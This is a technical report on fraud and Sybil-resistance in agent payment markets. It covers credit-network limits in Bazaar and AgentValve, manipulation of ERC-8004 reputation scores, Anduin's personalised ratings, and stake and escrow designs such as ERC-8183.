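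Newcomers get their first links from a refundable deposit or from friends, who risk their own links. Each fraud that a buyer reports reduces the links between honest users and the fraudster's accounts by at least the value of the fraud. The total reported fraud therefore cannot exceed the value of the fraudster's earlier honest trade plus any links gained from friends or deposits.

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 8.9 million ratings from 3.2 million British eBay users, covering 90 days and five product categories. They built the network from 80% of the ratings and ran the other 20% through it. The share of good sales that Bazaar wrongly flagged ranged from 1.1% for clothes to 4.7% for electronics. These rates cover only users with at least five trades. Post and colleagues left out the others because many regular users trade only once in 90 days, so the rates don't show how often Bazaar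 would block real newcomers.

They also estimated how much fraud Bazaar might have stopped. For some sellers, the badly rated sales were worth more than the well rated ones. The excess came to £164,792, or 36% of the value of all badly rated sales, and Bazaar would have flagged it. Some of the bad ratings may have come from buyers who disliked what they bought but were not defrauded.

### One payment, step by step

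Bazaar relies on an operator who sees every sale. AgentValve replaces the operator with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which holds the official record of all links. Each link has a direction and a trust capacity. If the link from E to B has a capacity of $8, payments totaling up to $8 can pass from E towards B at one time.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, agent E buys something from C for 5 units and reaches C through B. Suppose the units are dollars, the link from E to B has a capacity of $8, the link from B to C has a capacity of $10, and E has no direct link to C.

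1. E gets a route from a pathfinder, a program outside the blockchain that reads the public record of links. Anyone can run one. A route may split the payment over several paths.
2. E submits the route to the contract, which does not rely on the pathfinder being right. It checks that every path leads from E to C without visiting an agent twice, that the paths are not too long or too many, that the amounts add up to $5 and that every link has enough capacity available.
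3. If the route passes, the contract transfers the full $5 to C and reserves $5 on both links in a single step. If any check fails, nothing changes.
4. After C has delivered, or failed to, E rates the purchase.

| | E to B: available | E to B: reserved | B to C: available | B to C: reserved | E to C: available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $8 | $0 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| While E has not rated it | $3 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
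| After a positive rating | $8 | $0 | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| After a neutral rating, or none by the deadline | $8 | $0 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| After a negative rating | $3 | $0 | $5 | $0 | $0 |

C can also rate E. A negative rating removes up to $5 of any capacity C had extended to E, but a positive rating creates no capacity.

B neither pays nor receives money, and the payment goes through without anyone asking B for approval, as with rippling. If C delivers nothing, E loses $5, while B loses only capacity. In a credit network whose other members are honest, a participant that gave the attackers no credit loses nothing. AgentValve does not protect individual buyers in this way. E loses money because B extended capacity to C, even though E extended none.

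The capacities also differ from bilateral credit limits in that E does not choose how far to trust C. Every positive rating raises the capacity by the price of the purchase, and Zhang and colleagues list no operation for lowering it at will. If E's principal hears that hackers have taken over C, E can stop buying from C, but it has no direct way to stop other agents from reaching C through E's link.

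Because the blockchain puts all transactions in order, two buyers can never use the same capacity at once. If both want the last $5 on a link, the contract rejects the later payment, and that buyer must find another route. In their simulation of heavy traffic, Zhang and colleagues also tested pathfinders whose information was four blocks out of date. When demand was spread evenly, 84% of payments went through on the first attempt, and all went through if rejected buyers tried a fresh route. When demand was concentrated on a few shared links, retrying raised the share only from 10% to 37%, because those links had run out of capacity.

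### How newcomers buy their first capacity

A new seller has no incoming links, so nobody can pay it. AgentValve solves this with agents called TrustRoots. The market's creator picks them in advance, and the proofs assume they are honest. The new seller pays a nonrefundable fee of, say, $20 and gets a $20 link from a TrustRoot, provided the root has enough left in its budget for such grants. If each sale is one cent, a $20 link allows up to 2,000 purchases to await a rating at the same time.

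A new buyer can make its first purchase through a TrustRoot without a link to it. The root's link to the seller must have enough capacity to cover the price. If the buyer then gives a positive rating, it gets its own link to the seller.

Fake identities do not make capacity cheaper. A thousand accounts that pay two cents each receive $20 of capacity in total, the same as one account that pays $20. If every buyer reports the fraud, a fraudster who buys $20 of capacity and cheats buyers out of $20 gains nothing. The buyers still lose their money, because the fee does not go to them. Zhang and colleagues mention destroying the fee as one option.

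The TrustRoots have considerable power for a market without a central operator. A corrupt root could grant its accomplices capacity up to its budget, and new buyers would be the most exposed, because their first payments need no capacity of their own.

### The limit on money at risk

The cut again consists of all links from honest agents to dishonest ones. Its capacity at time t is

C(t) = Σ (available capacity + reserved capacity),

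where the sum runs over all links in the cut. Let F(t) be the most that honest agents could lose at that moment, both on payments they have not yet rated and on further payments that the contract would accept. Zhang and colleagues prove that

F(t) ≤ C(t).

Every path from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller crosses the cut at least once, so a payment of $5 reserves at least $5 there. No two payments can reserve the same capacity. The unrated payments therefore add up to no more than the reserved part of the cut, and any further payments must fit into the available part. As in the original proof for credit networks, links among the attackers are not included in the sum. If the only links from honest agents to C and its Sybils are B's $10 link and another agent's $6 link, honest buyers can have at most $16 at risk.

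Reserving capacity makes this a limit on money. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) also calculates maximum flows from trusted starting points over past dealings, but this draft standard counts dealings rather than their value and converts the result into a trust score between 0 and 1. Payments don't use up the score. If 1,000 buyers see that a seller has a score of 0.8 on the same day and each pay $10, the seller can take $10,000 before the score changes.

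### The limit on destroyed capacity

Dishonest buyers can also do harm by rating their purchases negatively whatever the quality. Each negative rating destroys capacity on every link of the route, which leaves honest agents less capacity to trade with one another.

AgentValve limits this by allowing at most L links in a path. Let D be the total capacity that attackers have destroyed on links between honest agents, and P the total they have paid to honest sellers. Then

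D ≤ (L − 1) × P.

The proof follows a path that starts with a dishonest buyer. The path has to enter the honest part of the network over a link from a dishonest agent to an honest one. This entry link is one of the L links, so at most L − 1 other links can connect honest agents. The negative rating also destroys capacity on the entry link. Attackers gain a dollar of entry capacity only by paying an honest seller a dollar and rating the purchase positively, so they can never use up more than P dollars of it. A new buyer's first purchase through a TrustRoot needs no entry link, but it destroys at most one dollar of honest capacity per dollar paid to an honest seller.

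The proof shows why AgentValve's links have a direction. In Bazaar, a sale links buyer and seller in both directions. Under that rule, attackers could gain entry capacity by selling to honest agents, earning money while they prepared the attack.

Suppose L is 6. An attacker buys $100 of goods from an honest seller and rates them positively, which gives it a $100 entry link. It then sends $100 to an accomplice over a path that includes four links between honest agents, and gives a negative rating, which destroys $400 of honest capacity. The accomplice keeps the second $100, so honest sellers have received only $100. If the path ended at an honest seller instead, the attacker would destroy $500 but would have paid honest sellers $200 in total. The attacker can therefore destroy at most $4 for each dollar it pays honest sellers, less than the $5 in the formula. Zhang and colleagues note that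 max(1, L − 2) × P is also a valid limit, but they keep the simpler one.

P counts the attackers' payments, which can exceed their actual costs. The attacker in the example received goods for its first $100 and may be able to use or resell them. If the seller refunds the money, the entry link stays in place, and the attack costs little more than transaction fees.

### Testing the limits

Zhang and colleagues tested the first limit on a graph of real transfers between owners of registered AI agents on Ethereum. They marked five groups of accounts as attackers and placed up to 10,000 Sybil (fake) identities behind each. They compared AgentValve with two market-wide scoring rules. One counts a seller's positive ratings, and the other adds up the reported value of its well-rated sales. Both allow larger payments to sellers with higher totals. They adjusted both rules to allow the same exposure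 as AgentValve when there was one fake identity. With 10,000 fake identities, the two rules allowed 10,000 times as much exposure, while AgentValve's limit did not change.

The test shows that the software works as intended, but its outcome was known in advance because the theorem guarantees a constant limit for AgentValve, and the two rules were set up so that their limits grow in proportion to the number of identities.

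Results on destroyed capacity were less predictable. On the Ethereum graph, five well-connected attackers destroyed an average of 0.5 units of honest capacity per unit paid when paths could have up to two links, 3.6 units with up to eight links and 3.1 with up to sixteen. The maximums under the formula were 1, 7 and 15. Longer paths often included a link with little capacity, which limited how much the attacker could send. On artificial paths with equal capacities, the ratio reached the maximum of 15, but this count includes every link that starts at an honest agent, even if the last link may lead to an accomplice.

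The formula also treats all links alike, although some matter far more than others. When Zhang and colleagues removed the most central of the Ethereum graph's 1,628 links, they disconnected 12% of the pairs that had been connected. Removing a randomly chosen link disconnected only 0.3% on average. Removing the 50 most central links disconnected half of the pairs, whereas removing the most central 5% of links in a synthetic network of 2,048 agents disconnected under 2%.

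The median link in the Ethereum graph had a capacity of about $12, so an attacker might be able to exhaust an important link cheaply. The test did not cover this, because it gave every link the same capacity and let the attacker reach any link.

### What a payment costs

Paying over a single link costs 4 to 21 cents in Ethereum fees, depending on how busy the network is, which is about three times the fee for an ordinary token transfer. A path of eight links costs 11 to 56 cents, and a positive rating adds 1 to 7 cents. To reduce fees, the contract stores only a short fingerprint of the list of amounts reserved on every link, and whoever submits the rating supplies the list again. This lowers the cost of a payment by up to 41% on long routes with many paths.

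Even so, the fees are too high for most of what agents buy today. The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on the Base blockchain averaged 32 cents, and the median x402 payment in mid-2026 was one cent. Cheaper blockchains would help. Zhang and colleagues cite median costs of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base for submitting a rating to an agent registry. If AgentValve's fees fell by the same factor, a payment over one link would cost between 0.2 and 1 cent, still a large addition to a one-cent purchase.

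### How many payments go through

To see how AgentValve would work in today's market, Zhang and colleagues collected Ethereum transactions from 29 January to 2 August 2026. They kept only transfers between two owners of agents in the ERC-8004 registry, which left 12,527 of 491,079 transactions, connecting 1,055 owners. Since the transfers had no reliable ratings, they assumed that every buyer had been satisfied, which makes the links as strong as they could be.

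Despite this assumption, the network was very sparse, with 137 separate pieces. Only 1.8% of possible payer-payee pairs had a path between them. Zhang and colleagues then tried 100 payments of up to $12 between pairs that did. For 44 of these payments, no combination of routes had enough capacity. Limits on the length and number of paths blocked more payments, as the table shows. The synthetic network had 8,192 agents, each with six outgoing links of random capacity.

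| Longest path allowed | Most paths per payment | Payments admitted, Ethereum graph | Payments admitted, synthetic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% | 0% |
| 6 links | 4 | 41% | 85% |
| 10 links | 8 | 50% | 100% |

If payers and payees were drawn at random from the whole Ethereum graph, even the most generous setting would admit only about 1% of payments, because most pairs have no path between them. Allowing longer paths admits more trade but also raises the limit on destroyed capacity, from P at two links to 9P at ten.

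Actual demand is not random, and 87% of transfers in the Ethereum data repeated an earlier transfer between the same payer and payee. A repeat payment needs no intermediary once the payer has a large enough direct link to the payee. But for these purchases, the buyer could get much the same protection without paying blockchain fees by keeping a private record of what it has bought from each seller. The network is most useful for the remaining 13%, where the buyer and seller have not dealt with each other before.

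Zhang and colleagues present the synthetic network as a picture of a more mature market. That may be too optimistic, because the network's links are spread evenly and a path connects every pair. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments instead form separate stars, each with a group of buyers around one recipient. Only about 2.5% of payment links had a link in the opposite direction, and most pairs among the 40 largest recipients had no buyer in common. Much of this traffic takes place inside clusters of linked wallets, so genuine trade may have a different shape. However, ordinary buying from specialised sellers would also form stars.

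Such stars are a serious problem for AgentValve because its links point from buyers to sellers. B can connect E to C only if E has bought from B and B has bought from C. A price feed that buys nothing has no outgoing links, so no path can pass through it. Bazaar's links run both ways, so E could still reach a new seller there through another customer of the same price feed. In AgentValve, most first purchases in a star-shaped market would have to go through a TrustRoot. An established buyer might have to register a new identity to make such a purchase, since the protocol offers them to newly registered agents.

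In the Ethereum graph, 41% of links had a link in the opposite direction, far more than in the x402 data. The two sources cover different activity. Zhang and colleagues counted transfers of ether, Ethereum's own currency, between agent owners, but agents mostly pay in USDC on other blockchains. Their graph may therefore miss much of the trade between agents, and the 44% figure is a rough guide at best.

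### Losses that add up over time

The limit F(t) ≤ C(t) applies at each moment and leaves out money that buyers have already lost on payments whose ratings are final. Total losses from repeated fraud can therefore far exceed C(t), by an amount that depends on whether buyers notice the fraud.

Suppose the links from honest agents to a dishonest seller have a total capacity of $100. In each round, the seller uses all of it to sell worthless answers, and then the buyers' deadline for rating them passes. If every buyer rates the answers negatively, the seller loses the capacity after the first round and the fraud ends. If nobody rates the purchases, AgentValve treats them as neutral and restores the $100. If the buyers believe the answers and rate them positively, the capacity doubles each round, because every buyer also gains a direct link to the seller.

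| Buyers' response | Capacity after one round | Total loss after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ratings | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| No ratings | $100 | $100 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Positive ratings | $200 | $100 | $3,100 | $102,300 |

The theorem holds in all three cases. In the tenth round of the last case, the seller takes $51,200, exactly the capacity of the cut at that time. That case assumes that enough buyers want to use the growing capacity, but even in the middle case the seller gets ten times the original limit.

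Unnoticed fraud is a realistic danger when agents buy information. A buyer may be unable to tell an invented weather forecast from a real one until the weather arrives, and an agent may rate a purchase positively just because the file is in the right format. The proofs assume that honest buyers can rate every payment before the deadline, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that buyers may not recognise a failure in time. A longer deadline would help, but it would also keep capacity reserved for longer, so they suggest different deadlines for different services. Bazaar has the same weakness.

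For fraud that buyers do report in time, the rules imply a limit on the total loss. Each reported fraud removes at least its own value from the cut, and capacity enters the cut in only three ways. Hence

total reported losses ≤ capacity granted to the attackers at the start + fees they paid + their well-rated sales to honest buyers.

A patient attacker can increase the last term by selling genuine data that costs almost nothing to copy. After selling $10,000 of it, the attacker can cheat buyers out of $10,000. This is a form of the trust-building attack on credit networks. It is easier under AgentValve than under DeFigueiredo and Barr's proposed rule, in which trust grows with the buyer's gains rather than the full price.

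### Blocking capacity without destroying it

An attacker can also disrupt trade by sending a payment and leaving it unrated, which keeps the capacity on the route reserved until the deadline. The contract then releases all of it, including the capacity on the attacker's own entry link, so the attacker can immediately do the same again. In the earlier example, the attacker could use negative ratings to destroy $400 of honest capacity only once for each $100 it had spent with honest sellers, but it can block the same $400 repeatedly by leaving payments unrated.

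If the payment goes to an accomplice, the attackers also keep the money. With a deadline of one week, they would need 52 payments a year to block the $400 almost continuously. At Zhang and colleagues' prices, the fees for these payments would total less than $30. The attackers would also need the initial $100 entry link and $100 of capacity leading to the accomplice, which they could buy from a TrustRoot if the path ran through it. The limit on destroyed capacity does not cover this attack, because it applies only to capacity that negative ratings remove permanently.

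Payment networks have had this problem before. *Congestion Attacks in Payment Channel Networks* (Mizrahi and Zohar, 2020) showed how an attacker could cheaply paralyse links in Bitcoin's Lightning network for several days by filling them with unfinished payments.

Zhang and colleagues leave a full solution to future work. AgentValve's limits on the length and number of paths already restrict how much one payment can block, and the network could also limit how many unrated payments a little-trusted buyer may have. Another idea is to reserve more capacity close to the buyer. A $4 payment over three links would reserve $16 on the first, $8 on the second and $4 on the third, instead of $4 on each. Each dollar of the attacker's own capacity would then block only 75 cents further along the path, down from $2. But honest buyers would need $16 of capacity on their first link to make a $4 purchase,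 and many would not have it in a network as sparse as the Ethereum graph.

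## The ERC-8004 registry: shared reputation scores for agents

In the Ethereum data used to test AgentValve, only 1.8% of possible payer-payee pairs had a path between them. A shared reputation score works without a path, so any buyer can look up any seller and pay it at once, even if the two have no trading partner in common. A buyer who has a bad experience can also warn everybody else. With credit limits alone, each new buyer might have to lose a little money before learning that a seller was dishonest.

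Shared ratings could also keep one company from controlling who gets to trade. According to SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, when one catalogue of agents publishes a rating in a standard format, that rating can affect how every other catalogue ranks sellers. A seller could then keep its record when it moves to another marketplace. CryptoSlate quotes Ethereum's official account as promising that AI services will "interoperate without gatekeepers".

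But the operator of a site such as eBay can check sellers' identities, accept ratings only from buyers, and ban accounts. These measures can fail, as they did with the fraudster who used 260 eBay accounts, but they can make new identities harder to get. In an open registry nobody can impose them, and anyone who pays the blockchain fee can write ratings from as many accounts as they like.

### The three registries

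ERC-8004 is the main open registry for AI agents. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. According to Taiko's *ERC-8004*, teams from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 but is still officially a draft. It has three parts, each a smart contract that runs separately on every blockchain.

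The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The number is a token that its owner can sell. Ratings are attached to the number, so a buyer also gets the agent's record, even if they then run different software under that number.

The Reputation Registry stores feedback about agents. A reviewer submits a number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and optionally a link to a file with details, which may include proof of payment. The registry rejects feedback from the agent's owner and operators but accepts it from any other account.

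The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, other parties could put up money and redo the job, or secure hardware could confirm which program ran. As of mid-May 2026, it was not yet running on any of the three blockchains with the most agents, so buyers there had only the ratings.

The designers expected Sybil attacks. In early drafts, a buyer could leave feedback only if the seller had authorised it first. In a later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, they acknowledged that this rule would stop only some spam and that Sybils could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. One developer argued on the standard's discussion thread for dropping the rule because it discouraged feedback without improving its quality. The contracts that went live do not include the rule.

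De Rossi and colleagues wanted the registry to make ratings public in a common format, and expected others to build scoring systems that would determine which reviewers to trust. The live contract therefore averages ratings only from reviewers the buyer names. But a buyer who doesn't know which sellers are honest usually doesn't know which reviewers are honest either.

### What the registry contained

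*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong et al., June 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registry's launch until 13 May 2026. The dataset contains 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
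| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
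| Median fee for submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Evidence is optional, so a rating without it may still be genuine. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test was lenient, because a transfer to anyone counted, not only one to the agent being rated.

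A new account needs some of its blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced these first transfers back from account to account, across all three blockchains, and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. They ignored sources that were smart contracts, because unrelated people often use the same contract.

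A common source suggests common control but doesn't prove it, since two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange may also share a source. However, the largest groups also behaved like automated campaigns. Their accounts worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels. One account on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

The purpose of this activity is less clear. Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed them on Base. Some of the flagged accounts may have been testing software or collecting rewards for activity.

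In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that agents rarely rated each other and that 95% of the agents on Ethereum had no reviewer by 9 June. Buyers therefore had no shared reviews of most agents to draw on.

### How one rating can outweigh thousands

The Reputation Registry accepts any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, because its designers wanted it to hold measurements such as revenue and response time as well as ratings. Reviewers also use different scales for the same label. For example, some ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum are out of 5 and others are out of 100.

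Suppose a seller has n honest ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to move the average to a target t. After one more rating x, the average is (nm + x)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to t gives

x = (n + 1)t − nm.

If a bad seller has 20 honest ratings that average 10 out of 100, one more rating of 1,690 raises its average to 90 (21 × 90 − 20 × 10 = 1,690). An attacker can lower a rival's average in the same way. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

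If the contract rejected ratings above 100, the attacker would need several top ratings instead. The honest ratings fall short of the target by n(t − m) points in total, and each rating of 100 makes up 100 − t of them. The attacker therefore needs

k = n(t − m)/(100 − t)

top ratings, rounded up. For the bad seller this is 20 × 80/10 = 160 ratings, which would cost 43 cents on Base. On the same limited scale, 171 ratings of zero would pull the most-rated agent below 90, for 46 cents at Base's fees. A bounded scale thus stops the attack with one extreme number but adds little to the cost.

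Most real agents would be easier to promote than the seller in the example, because they have few ratings. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

Replacing the average with the median would not help much either. It would limit the harm from one extreme rating, but an attacker could still control the score by outnumbering the honest reviewers. Against 20 honest ratings, 21 fake ones are enough, and they cost about 6 cents on Base. The attacker may not need fake accounts. CertiK's *The Rise of the Agent Economy, Part 2*, a review of the registry's code, found that one account can rate the same agent repeatedly and that every rating has equal weight. It also found that very large ratings could overflow the calculation, so an agent with only positive ratings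 might show a negative average.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a settled payment or a confirmed task, limiting the combined influence of accounts with the same funder, and making influence more expensive where more money is at stake. Proof of payment alone would be a weak barrier, because a seller can pay itself through a fake customer. Ling and colleagues traced a cluster of 337 wallets in which circular payments cost about a fiftieth of a cent each. A cap on each funder's influence would be stronger, but an attacker could hide where its accounts' money comes from.

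The possible gains from manipulation are also small so far. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median had received only 70 cents in x402 payments, though that is 259 times the cost of a rating. The study measured how easily scores can be manipulated and did not look for buyers who lost money by relying on a false score.

### Scores that treat all accounts alike

Better formulas cannot fully solve the problem. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation score can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if renaming the accounts does not change it. Averages, medians and customer counts are symmetric because they depend only on who rated or paid whom, not on who is asking.

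An attacker can defeat a symmetric score by copying an entire market. Suppose a market has 50 accounts, and T is the seller with the highest score. The attacker opens 50 more accounts and has them rate and pay each other exactly as the original 50 did. If every original swapped names with its copy, the records would look the same, so a symmetric score must rate T and its copy equally. The attacker now owns a seller that ranks as high as T but has never served a real customer.

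The trick fails if B calculates scores from its own position in the network. B has bought from accounts in the original market and from none in the copy, so it can tell the two halves apart. If B scores each seller by the maximum flow from itself to that seller, T's copy scores zero. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores of this kind are Sybil-proof. A platform that verifies identities also avoids their impossibility result, because it can tell the originals from the copies.

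A score that starts from the buyer can still be unsafe. Personalised PageRank, for example, follows links at random from the buyer's position and scores each account by how often it comes up. Stannat and colleagues describe an attacker that creates a single Sybil and very strong links in both directions between itself and the Sybil. A random walk that reaches either account tends to stay between the two, which raises their scores, and the attacker can obtain far more work from others than it contributed.

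A newer draft standard from Ethereum also lets each agent decide for itself which others to trust. Each agent publishes its own endorsements and can withdraw them at any time. An agent can also deny another agent, and when it makes its own decisions, that denial overrides everyone else's endorsements of the denied agent.

### Anduin: ratings from nearby payments

Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues proposed in November 2026, is a compromise between a shared score and a credit network. It uses payments already recorded on blockchains, so nobody has to write reviews or set limits, but it calculates each rating from the position of the buyer who requests it.

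For buyer B, Anduin looks at the sellers B has already paid, finds their other customers, and checks where else those customers spend money. Suppose B has paid seller P $4. Another customer, X, has paid $8 to P and $8 to a seller Q that B has never used. A third customer, Y, has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three rules for rating Q:

- The flow rule calculates the maximum flow from B to Q through P and its customers. B's $4 is the bottleneck, so the rating is 4.
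- The sum rule lets each customer use B's full $4 separately and adds the results. X contributes 4 and Y contributes 1, so the rating is 5.
- The amplified rule multiplies B's $4 by the number of customers who connect P to Q, which is two, and then calculates the flow. The rating is 8.

If Q is a fraud, its owner can create any number of fake customers and have them pay Q. This costs only fees because the owner keeps the money. But these customers count only if they also pay P, and P keeps that money. Ramji and colleagues proved that, under all three rules, a fraudulent seller's rating cannot exceed the total that its owner's accounts have paid to honest sellers that B already uses.

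The researchers tested the rules on part of their x402 data, 24.4 million payments from the 90 days before 21 June 2026. For each buyer, they checked how highly Anduin ranked the first new seller that the buyer paid in the following 30 days. They could test only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because the rest did not come back or tried no new seller with at least two earlier customers. The average buyer had 381 candidate sellers, so a random guess would have been right about 0.3% of the time. They also calculated the cheapest way to put a fake seller at the top of all 813 buyers' lists.

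| Ranking rule | Buyers whose next seller came first | Cost of first place on all 813 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall use of the seller | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of fellow customers who paid the seller | 23.2% | $358 |
| Amount that fellow customers paid the seller | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Anduin, flow rule | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, sum rule | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Anduin, amplified rule | 22.8% | $8,259 |

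The amplified rule predicts almost as well as counting fellow customers, the method behind many online shops' recommendations, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The flow rule predicts poorly because it often gives several sellers the same rating. Ranking by overall use looks very secure only because the leading seller had so many payments; a place in the top ten would cost $848, compared with $1,145 under the amplified rule.

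The $8,259 is a fifth of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days, but an attacker would probably choose which buyers to target. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and first place on that buyer's list would cost the attacker $291 under the amplified rule. The attacker also receives services for its payments to honest sellers, so its real loss may be smaller.

The prediction test measures which sellers buyers chose, not whether those sellers delivered. Anduin counts every payment in a seller's favour, even if the buyer got nothing for it. In the data, 51% of buyer-seller pairs had only one payment, and Anduin doesn't distinguish buyers who were disappointed from those who needed nothing more. A fraudster that cheats each customer once could raise its rating with its victims' payments. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that no honest buyer has paid the fake seller.

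It also assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers B already uses. Suppose B once bought $5 of genuine data from P, and P belongs to the attacker. The attacker creates 100 fake customers, each of which pays $5 to P and $5 to the fake seller. The attacker gets all of this money back and pays $3.40 in fees for the 200 payments, at an average of 1.7 cents each. Under the flow rule, the fake seller's score from this route is still at most 5, but under the sum and amplified rules it is 500. The sum and amplified rules predict best, but they are also the easiest to manipulate once an attacker has made one honest sale to the buyer.

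Anduin also loses some advantages of a shared score. A buyer that has never paid anyone sees no ratings, and a new seller has none until a fellow customer tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from an approved list.

### Why a rating does not cap the loss

An attacker that spends $291 to top the largest buyer's list might receive ten cents or several thousand dollars. Anduin does not limit what a buyer loses when a rating is wrong, and neither do the shared scores that Zhang and colleagues criticise.

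B's total losses would not be limited even if it never paid a seller more than that seller's rating. Suppose B has paid an honest seller P at least $10. The attacker sets up 100 fake sellers and one fake customer, which pays P $10 and then pays $10 to each fake seller, reusing the same money. Under the flow rule, each fake seller then has a rating of 10, and buying from one does not lower the Anduin ratings of the others, so B could lose $1,000 to an attacker that spent $10 plus fees. Under AgentValve, all the fake sellers would have to share the same $10.

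A buyer can also use ratings and limits together. It might choose new sellers by their Anduin ratings but risk no more than 50 cents on each and $5 on all new sellers combined. This would cap its losses from false ratings at $5 while still letting it use good ratings instead of trying sellers at random.

### Curated lists and identity checks

Ramji and colleagues also compare Anduin with systems in which somebody controls access. On a curated list, people review each seller before listing it. This keeps out most Sybils and gives buyers some information about quality, but reviewers can't keep up with a fast-growing market, and everyone depends on the operator's judgement. Identity credentials scale better, because an issuer can certify that a distinct person or company is behind an account without reviewing its services. They make Sybils harder to create, but a seller with a verified name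 can still deliver bad data. Standards designed for people also fit software agents poorly.

These comparisons are based on how the systems work rather than on measured fraud, so it is hard to say how much safer a platform for AI agents would be in practice. Platforms are already forming on top of the open registry. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to other addresses. Another service, Helixa, calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base instead of using the registry's averages. Buyers who use that score have to trust Helixa instead of judging the reviewers themselves.

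Identity checks could also make credit limits more effective. If every agent had to name a verified principal, a lender could apply one limit to all of that principal's agents. The principal could then not get more credit from that lender by opening more accounts, unless it could borrow or buy other people's identities.

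## Stakes, escrow and pooled reserves for agents

If an unknown agent posts a stake, a buyer can deal with it without a shared trading partner, a rating or a verified name. The stake can repay a victim, whereas a credit limit only caps the loss. Stakes also make identities expensive, because a cheat that abandons its account loses its stake and has to post another for its next account.

Money can stand behind a promise in three ways:

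| | Who puts up the money | What happens after a breach | Who judges the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | The seller, in advance | The seller forfeits some or all of it | A program, a verifier or a vote |
| Escrow | The buyer, for one purchase | The buyer gets the payment back | An evaluator named in advance |
| Insurance | A third party, in return for a premium | The insurer pays up to a limit | An evaluator or the insurer |

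A forfeited stake does not always go to the victim. In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, half goes to a treasury and half to an insurance pool. In *The Agent Economy* (2026), an insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from the agent's stake or sponsor.

### Judging a breach

A lender can enforce a credit limit by checking its own accounts, but collateral works only if somebody can tell who broke a promise. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested how far software can do this in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. In their system, an agent's provider registers a rule, such as "send email only to addresses on this list", and locks a reserve in a smart contract. Software records every action the agent takes and sends the user signed fingerprints of the record, so the provider can't secretly change it later.

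A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the record against the rule. If the verifier finds a breach, the user receives a fixed payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the bond goes to the provider. A provider that fails to hand over the record within three days loses the case. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to a stake than to insurance, because the provider funds the payouts itself. In the paper's example, the reserve is 1 ether and each payout is 0.1 ether, so ten successful claims empty it and later claimants wait until the provider adds money.

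On three collections of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the agents recorded permissions and other security data in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate to 7.4%. The rules cover only what a program can check in the record, such as whom the agent paid, and not whether a market summary was any good.

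### Escrow under ERC-8183

ERC-8183 is a draft Ethereum standard for escrow between agents, which Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, designed to work alongside the ERC-8004 registry. A $20 job goes like this:

1. The client creates the job, names an evaluator and sets a deadline. It agrees on the price with the provider, the agent that will do the work.
2. The client pays $20 into the contract.
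3. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the provider, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

Unlike an x402 buyer, the client gets its money back if the provider delivers nothing, and the provider knows that the client can't withdraw the money at will. But the standard allows the client to be its own evaluator, so a dishonest client could reject good work and still keep it. The provider also gets no pay for finished work if the evaluator never answers. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), a survey that tested the standard's reference contract, reports that the evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund.

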